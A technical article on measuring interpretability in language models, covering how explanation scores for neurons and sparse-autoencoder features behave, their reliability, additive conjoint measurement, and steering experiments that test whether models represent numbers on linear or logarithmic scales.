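Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that rank correlation can perform very badly, even though it tests degree without assuming any spacing. They tested 18 measures of agreement on neurons with known concepts, using yes/no annotations of which inputs contain each concept. In one test they removed half of the correct annotations at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In another they added as many false annotations as there were correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests.

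Pearson correlation passed both tests, and rank correlation failed both. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each measure scored correct labels higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, Pearson correlation reached 0.88, AUC 0.77 and rank correlation 0.09.

Rank correlation does poorly because it gives equal weight to every step in the ranking, including steps between inputs that barely activate the neuron. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 texts, and those 10 have the highest activations. If the other 990 all have slightly different activations, a perfect yes/no label gets a rank correlation of only 0.17. For a sparse-autoencoder feature that is exactly zero on the other 990 texts, those texts tie and the same label scores almost 1.

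AUC fails for a different reason, which also affects how researchers choose texts. EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer that marked every "stop" could still get a high simulation score. Suppose that in a representative sample of 1,000 texts, the feature is active in one, and the broad label fits that text and one other. If the feature is treated as either on or off, the Pearson correlation is 0.71, a clear penalty for the extra text. The AUC is 0.9995, because one false positive among 999 inactive texts barely lowers it.

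To save money, researchers often use a sample made up half of the feature's top texts and half of random texts. Pearson correlation then usually stops penalizing a broad label, because 25 random texts have about a 2.5% chance of including one that shows the label is too broad. With this kind of sample, Pearson correlation also failed the test with added annotations.

Pearson correlation is not the only measure that passes these tests. Two measures of overlap, the F1 score and the intersection over union, also passed, as did the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues computed these measures after marking a fixed top percentage of activations as high, so an increasing recoding of the activations would not change the results. The measures identified correct labels slightly less well than Pearson correlation, at 0.81 to 0.84, probably because reducing activations to high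 and low discards information. But the annotations in both tests recorded only presence or absence, so passing the tests does not show that a measure can detect a mistake about degree.

### How much scores vary for other reasons

A difference between two scores means little if repeating the procedure would change them just as much. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for all four scores. They used sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 active features per experiment. In each experiment they varied one part of the procedure:

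- the corpus, meaning the collection of texts (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, a random choice of ten texts from a feature's top 100, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each original
- the architecture of the autoencoder, with three types.

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

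| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Most scores change little when the label is paraphrased, but none is reliable when the texts change. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But such differences can't explain the variation between draws from a single corpus. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

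Simulation and purity, the two scores that use differences in activation strength, were the least reliable across draws. On Pythia, the mean simulation score over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With 239 features, chance should move this mean by only about 0.02, so something that affected many features at once probably differed between draws. The rankings also changed, which the same shift in every feature's score would not cause. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

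For every score and both models, corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variance in scores than architecture did. In the detailed results, architecture accounted for 15% of the variance for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. The main text gives somewhat different percentages, including 11% for detection on Apertus, but the conclusion is the same. A paper that compares two autoencoders using one corpus and one draw therefore can't safely attribute a difference in scores to the autoencoders.

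Van der Ben and colleagues varied the pipeline but not the scale of the activations, so their results only limit how small a scale effect anyone could notice between two separate runs. In the worked example, taking logs raised the first label's score by 0.10, which would be easy to miss if a new draw can change a score by several times as much. Computing the correlation with and without the logarithm on the same texts, label and predictions avoids this problem, because any difference must then come from the scale. The second calculation requires no further calls to a language model.

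The scale could still affect the label itself. The explainers in this study received the strength of each activation alongside the text, so recoding the activations first might have led to different labels. Testing this would require generating new labels, with enough samples to separate the effect of the scale from random variation.

### Sensitivity and human annotations

Two recent methods avoid scoring a written label, but they also record only whether a feature activates, not how strongly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature responds to texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

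In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less, where sensitivity is the share of new texts resembling a feature's examples that activate it. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poorly matched texts don't explain the low sensitivity. A label can therefore describe a feature's examples well and also fit many texts that don't activate the feature.

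Sensitivity counts any activation above zero as a success. A feature with activations near 10 on its own examples and 0.1 on all ten new texts would have a perfect sensitivity of 1. Reporting how the new activations rank among the feature's usual activations would show this difference, and the result would still not depend on the scale.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features of image models with human annotations, such as whether a bird has a striped belly. They treated a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero, then looked for the group of features that best matched each annotation. They discarded activation strength on purpose, because they consider a feature poorly separated if it uses different strengths for different concepts. Their matches were better than those from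 a method that kept the strengths at predicting how features respond to a changed attribute.

Counting a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero suits attributes that are either present or absent, but it can give a feature a low score for a graded attribute. Suppose a feature's activation is 0.1 on plain birds and 5 on striped birds, and 10% of the birds are striped. With the cut-off at zero, the feature is active on every bird, and its F1 score for "striped" is 0.18 out of 1. Raising the cut-off to 1 gives a perfect score. Even then, yes/no annotations could not show whether the activation rises as the stripes become bolder. Testing that would require people to rank the birds by how striped they are.

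## What interventions can show about the scale a model uses

R², distances between activations, and label scores all describe activations on existing inputs. They don't depend on what the rest of the network does with those activations. One proposal is therefore to choose the scale that later layers use when they compute with the concept. To find it, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

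### Does later computation fix the scale?

The proposal has three premises, each of which can be false: that later layers use the direction a probe has found, that they treat certain steps along it as equal, and that a researcher can identify those steps from the output.

A probe can decode a magnitude that later layers don't use. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234, then swapped in activations from the same problem with 9999 as the first number. At the token for the digit 7, a linear probe can decode the number so far, which is 567 in the original and 999 in the replacement. Swapping the activation at that token in layer 8 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, the correct sum for 5698. If the addition had used the decoded value of 999, the first number would have become 9998 and the answer 11,232. Swaps at the other three digits also changed only the digit at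 that position. In this problem, the model added with the digits rather than the running magnitude, though one example can't establish a general rule.

Later layers may also treat different steps as equal in different tasks. In a sum, raising one number from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3 makes up for lowering the other by 1. In a product, raising one number from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4 makes up for halving the other. A model that does both tasks may need a linear scale for one and a logarithmic scale for the other. Sometimes no single scale fits, as with the attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compares character count with line width. It responds most when the count is slightly below the width, so one more character can raise or lower its response.

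The third premise depends on how the researcher measures the output, because two effects that are equal on one output scale can be unequal on another.

### Interactions that a recoding can remove

Psychologists have the same difficulty with memory experiments. Suppose people in two conditions recall fewer words after a delay, and the drop is larger in the second. The larger drop doesn't by itself show that the second group forgot faster. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that the probability of recall need not be a linear function of the information in memory. Depending on the curve that relates them, the same four probabilities (each group before and after the delay) can mean that the second group lost information faster, equally fast or more slowly.

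In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An interaction is removable if some increasing recoding of the outcome makes it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14 minutes, even though both are increases of 10 km/h.

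Steering usually means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. When the outcome is a probability, the choice of scale can determine which of two prompts steering seems to affect more. A language model first computes an unbounded score, called a logit, for each possible token, and then converts the logits to probabilities. With two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the log-odds. A change near a probability of 0.5 can be larger in probability but smaller in log-odds than a change near 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes outputs on both scales, with and without steering, so readers can check whether a comparison depends on the scale.

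The choice of scale can change how much larger one steering effect appears than another. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steers models' judgements of whether an answer is correct. One unit of steering changed the log-odds by 2.39 when the models replied "Yes" or "No", and by 0.46 in one of the formats where they replied with a letter. Raising the dose from −1 to +1 increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points in the Yes/No format and 2.7 in the letter format. The effect in the Yes/No format was 5.2 times as large in log-odds but 3.4 times as large in percentage points.

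A crossover interaction, in which the order of the outcomes reverses, remains under any order-preserving change of scale. If a step raises the output on one prompt and lowers it on another, it does so on every such scale. The same steering experiment may contain an example. In the letter format, the average effect was positive three quarters of the way through the network and negative (−0.16) nine tenths of the way through. If the sign also reverses on individual prompts, the choice of output scale cannot explain the reversal.

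### Additive conjoint measurement

Removing an interaction can also be a way to measure. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to derive spacing from order alone when two factors jointly affect an outcome. In their method, additive conjoint measurement, one tries to assign a number to each level of each factor so that the sums rank the outcomes in the observed order.

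The table gives an example from Loftus, in which one factor has levels a, b and c, the other has levels p, q and r, and the outcome is a probability. The numbers in brackets are sums that use a = 0, b = 2, c = 3, p = 0, q = 4 and r = 6.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 (6) | 0.70 (8) | 0.90 (9) |
| q | 0.45 (4) | 0.50 (6) | 0.65 (7) |
| p | 0.10 (0) | 0.35 (2) | 0.40 (3) |

The probabilities contain an interaction, since moving from b to c adds 0.20 in the top row and 0.05 in the bottom row. The sums have no interaction, because moving from b to c adds 1 in every row. The sums have the same order as the probabilities, including the tie at 0.50, so an increasing recoding can turn one into the other.

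Such numbers exist only if the order meets certain conditions. One is independence: the columns must have the same order in every row, and the rows the same order in every column. Another is double cancellation. If the outcomes do follow sums, then

1. r + b ≥ q + c, because 0.70 is more than 0.65.
2. q + a ≥ p + b, because 0.45 is more than 0.35.
3. Adding the two lines gives r + b + q + a ≥ q + c + p + b.
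4. Cancelling b and q on both sides leaves r + a ≥ p + c.

The table passes, because 0.50 is more than 0.40. In Loftus's second example, the bottom-right probability is 0.55 instead of 0.40. The rows and columns are still in a consistent order, so there is no crossover. But double cancellation fails, so no increasing recoding can make the table additive. With three levels per factor there is one such test, and with five levels there are 100. Failing any one of them rules out an additive scale.

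Other numbers also fit the first table, such as a = 0, b = 3, c = 4, p = 0, q = 5 and r = 8, but in every solution the step from a to b is larger than the step from b to c. Moving from a to b exactly offsets dropping from r to q, since both outcomes are 0.50. Moving from b to c does not fully offset that drop, since 0.65 is less than 0.70. Difference measurement requires someone to compare the gaps directly, whereas here we infer the comparison from how the factors offset each other. Judged only by the probabilities in the top row, the two steps would have looked equal.

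More levels of each factor narrow the possible spacing further. The spacing is completely fixed if any change in one factor can be exactly offset by some change in the other, and no step is infinitely larger than another. The numbers for each factor then form an interval scale. Each factor's zero can be chosen separately, but a change of unit must apply to both.

Even then, adding the numbers is partly a convention. Luce and Narens (1983) note that classical physics usually represents joint effects as products, and that taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory representation as sums. In the product form, the levels 0, 2 and 3 become 1, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second step now has the larger difference. In both forms, moving from a to b offsets dropping from r to q. Anyone claiming that steps are equal therefore has to specify what makes them equal, such as each offsetting the same change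 in the other factor.

Measuring a network's internal scale this way requires at least one of the factors to be an intervention. If both factors are numbers in an addition problem, the resulting scale would describe addition rather than the model, because any model that answers correctly will put the sums in the right order, whether it stores the numbers as digits, logarithms or anything else.

### What three experiments tested

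Zhu and colleagues tested whether pushing a model's activations along a number direction makes its answer larger. They gave Mistral-7B 1,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They took the direction from a probe for log₂ of the model's own answer, scaled it to length 2, and added it to the activations in several consecutive layers at each new token. They counted a trial as a success if the new answer was larger than the original. The highest success rate was 0.73, for layers 14 to 19, well above the rate for a control that only lengthened the existing activation.

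By this criterion, an answer that rises by 1 counts as much as one that doubles, so the result supports a direction but doesn't show spacing. In the example Zhu and colleagues print, the answer rises from 6,455 to 12,515. With only one starting value, we can't tell whether the intervention added 6,060 or multiplied by 1.94.

Cacioli tested whether a magnitude direction affects comparisons. The experiment first used numbers written in digits, but both models were right over 97% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists such ceilings among the situations where the choice of scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. Cacioli then used the harder comparisons from the study's main task and pushed activations along the direction at four strengths. The table compares the average change in the probability of an answer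 with the change from pushing in random directions.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest logarithmic geometry) | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest logarithmic geometry) | 0.001 | 2.29 |

Cacioli's paper reports the effect of the magnitude direction at layer 23 of Llama as 0.001 in its results table but 0.011 in its discussion, which gives 0.009 for random directions. The discussion's figures reproduce the ratio of 1.22. The late effect is 4% or 39% of the early one, depending on which value is correct, but either way the magnitude direction did little better than a random one.

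In Llama, the layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry was not the one where pushing along this direction had a specific effect. The contrast in Mistral is mainly in the size of the effect, since the ratios of 2.85 and 2.29 are similar. The direction is also uncertain. Cacioli fitted the probe to 26 numbers with 4,096 activations each, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, as many other directions would have. Cacioli checked that the main direction of variation at each layer also followed log magnitude, with a correlation above 0.80. Late layers might still use magnitude in a way that pushing along one direction does not affect.

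At the early layers, stronger pushes had steadily larger effects. This tests the order of the pushes by strength, and the result would be the same whether the model's scale was linear or logarithmic. A test of spacing would have compared the effects of the same push on different pairs of numbers.

In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell tried to steer Llama-2-7b toward specific years. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added 100 times the point on the fitted date curve for a target year to the activation at the end of the title. He repeated this for 70 target years at each of the model's 32 layers, and measured the probability that the model would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target. The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's release decade. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer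 20. It also depended heavily on the target year.

Hitting a chosen year is a stricter test than producing a larger number, but Modell had labelled the points on the curve with calendar years when fitting it. Success shows that the point labelled 1985 makes 1985 more likely, which could be true whether or not the points for successive years were evenly spaced along the curve. Under the two-year window, a miss by three years also counts the same as a miss by fifty. Modell's plots of the full distribution of answers for each target are more informative, and show diagonal streaks where the completed year follows the target.

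Other interventions on numbers have tested order or direction. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* tests whether small steps along a direction produce small changes in the output and large steps produce large changes, with matching signs. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) fixed its doses in advance and edited two individual units in Qwen3-4B while the model chose a number from 1 to 30. The log ratio between the weights on 17 and 23 moved in the predicted direction for 70 of 72 doses. This is strong evidence about direction across 18 prompts, but 17 and 23 have only one gap between them, so the result doesn't compare gaps.

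### Equal steps from several starting values

A test of spacing needs the same step from different starting values. Let g(n) be the position along the direction when the model's unsteered answer is n. If later layers read the answer from this position alone, a step of length α changes the answer to the number n′ for which

g(n′) = g(n) + α

If g is linear, the difference n′ − n is the same for every starting value, whereas if g is a logarithm, the ratio n′/n is. The table extends Zhu and colleagues' example to two other starting values under three possible scales.

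| Unsteered answer | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,060 | 5,814 | 3,878 |
| 6,455 | 12,515 | 12,515 | 12,515 |
| 12,000 | 18,060 | 19,901 | 23,266 |

All three starting values are possible sums of two four-digit numbers, so Zhu and colleagues' 1,000 pairs of answers, before and after steering, could serve for a first version of this test. A full version would fit the direction on separate problems, use steps of several sizes both up and down, and repeat everything with random directions. It would also use one direction from a probe for n and another from a probe for log n. Only the model's answers can show which scale is right, because a given step always changes the log n probe's prediction by the same ratio and the n probe's prediction by the same difference.

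The researcher would then check whether the differences or the ratios vary less across starting values, relative to their respective averages. Also testing power laws, such as the square root, guards against choosing the better of two wrong scales. Using starting values with the same number of digits would help separate the effect of a number's magnitude from the effect of its length.

Conjoint measurement offers a version that does not depend on an output scale. The two factors are the starting value and the length of the step. The researcher finds the step that makes the model's outputs for 100 match its unsteered outputs for 1,000, then the step that makes its outputs for 1,000 match its unsteered outputs for 10,000. The two steps have the same length if the model uses a logarithmic scale, and the second is ten times as long if the scale is linear. This comparison uses only which outputs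 match, so no increasing recoding of the outputs can change the result. With more starting values and steps, the researcher could use double cancellation to test whether the two factors combine additively.

A comparison task can provide similar evidence from a yes-or-no output. Suppose a model correctly answers that 20 is larger than 10, and a researcher shifts the activation for 10 towards larger values until the answer flips. The size of the shift measures the gap between the two numbers on the model's scale. For 100 and 200, the shift should be the same size if the scale is logarithmic and ten times as large if it is linear.

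### Limits of the equal-step test

An intervention can create activations that the model never produces on ordinary text. When Zhu and colleagues steered the first six layers, the model answered with a string of meaningless letters. Modell's interventions, by contrast, barely affected the model's ability to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Malformed answers can also distort the numbers a researcher extracts. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which steers a model's answers about wagers and risk, therefore reports results both for all valid answers and for those containing exactly the two requested integers.

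Shorter steps reduce this risk but do not remove it. Pushing an activation along a magnitude direction does not change the digits encoded elsewhere in the layer, so the activation may combine the magnitude of 12,515 with the digits of 6,455. The answer would then depend on how later layers handle the mismatch, which alone could give equal steps unequal effects.

The readout may be nonlinear as well. Llama and Mistral rescale each activation to a standard size before computing each update from it. If an activation has a length of 10 and two steps of 10 are added at right angles to it, its component along the new direction, as a fraction of its total length, rises from 0 to 0.71 with the first step and to 0.89 with the second. Steps far larger than the natural variation can therefore make the scale look compressed even when the model encodes the quantity linearly. Later layers may also undo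 part of a change, which is called self-repair. Zhu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason they had to steer several consecutive layers to change the answers reliably.

Mistral writes numbers one digit at a time, and Zhu and colleagues repeated the push at every new token, so several pushes together produced the rise from 6,455 to 12,515. Models may also favour round numbers, which further complicates interpreting the output. Using the median of the model's possible answers helps, because an increasing recoding leaves the same answer in the middle.

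Unlike numbers, a model's harm ratings have no raw or log scale with a definite meaning, and the unsteered ratings don't show which output belongs to which input. If a step raises one text's rating from 2 to 3 and another's from 3 to 4, the two changes are equal only if the ratings are evenly spaced, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. The researcher can avoid this assumption by matching, which means measuring how far the activation for one text must move before the model rates it like another. But a scale from 1 to 4 has so few levels that many different steps would produce the same match, so the researcher would need a finer output, such as the model's probability for each rating.
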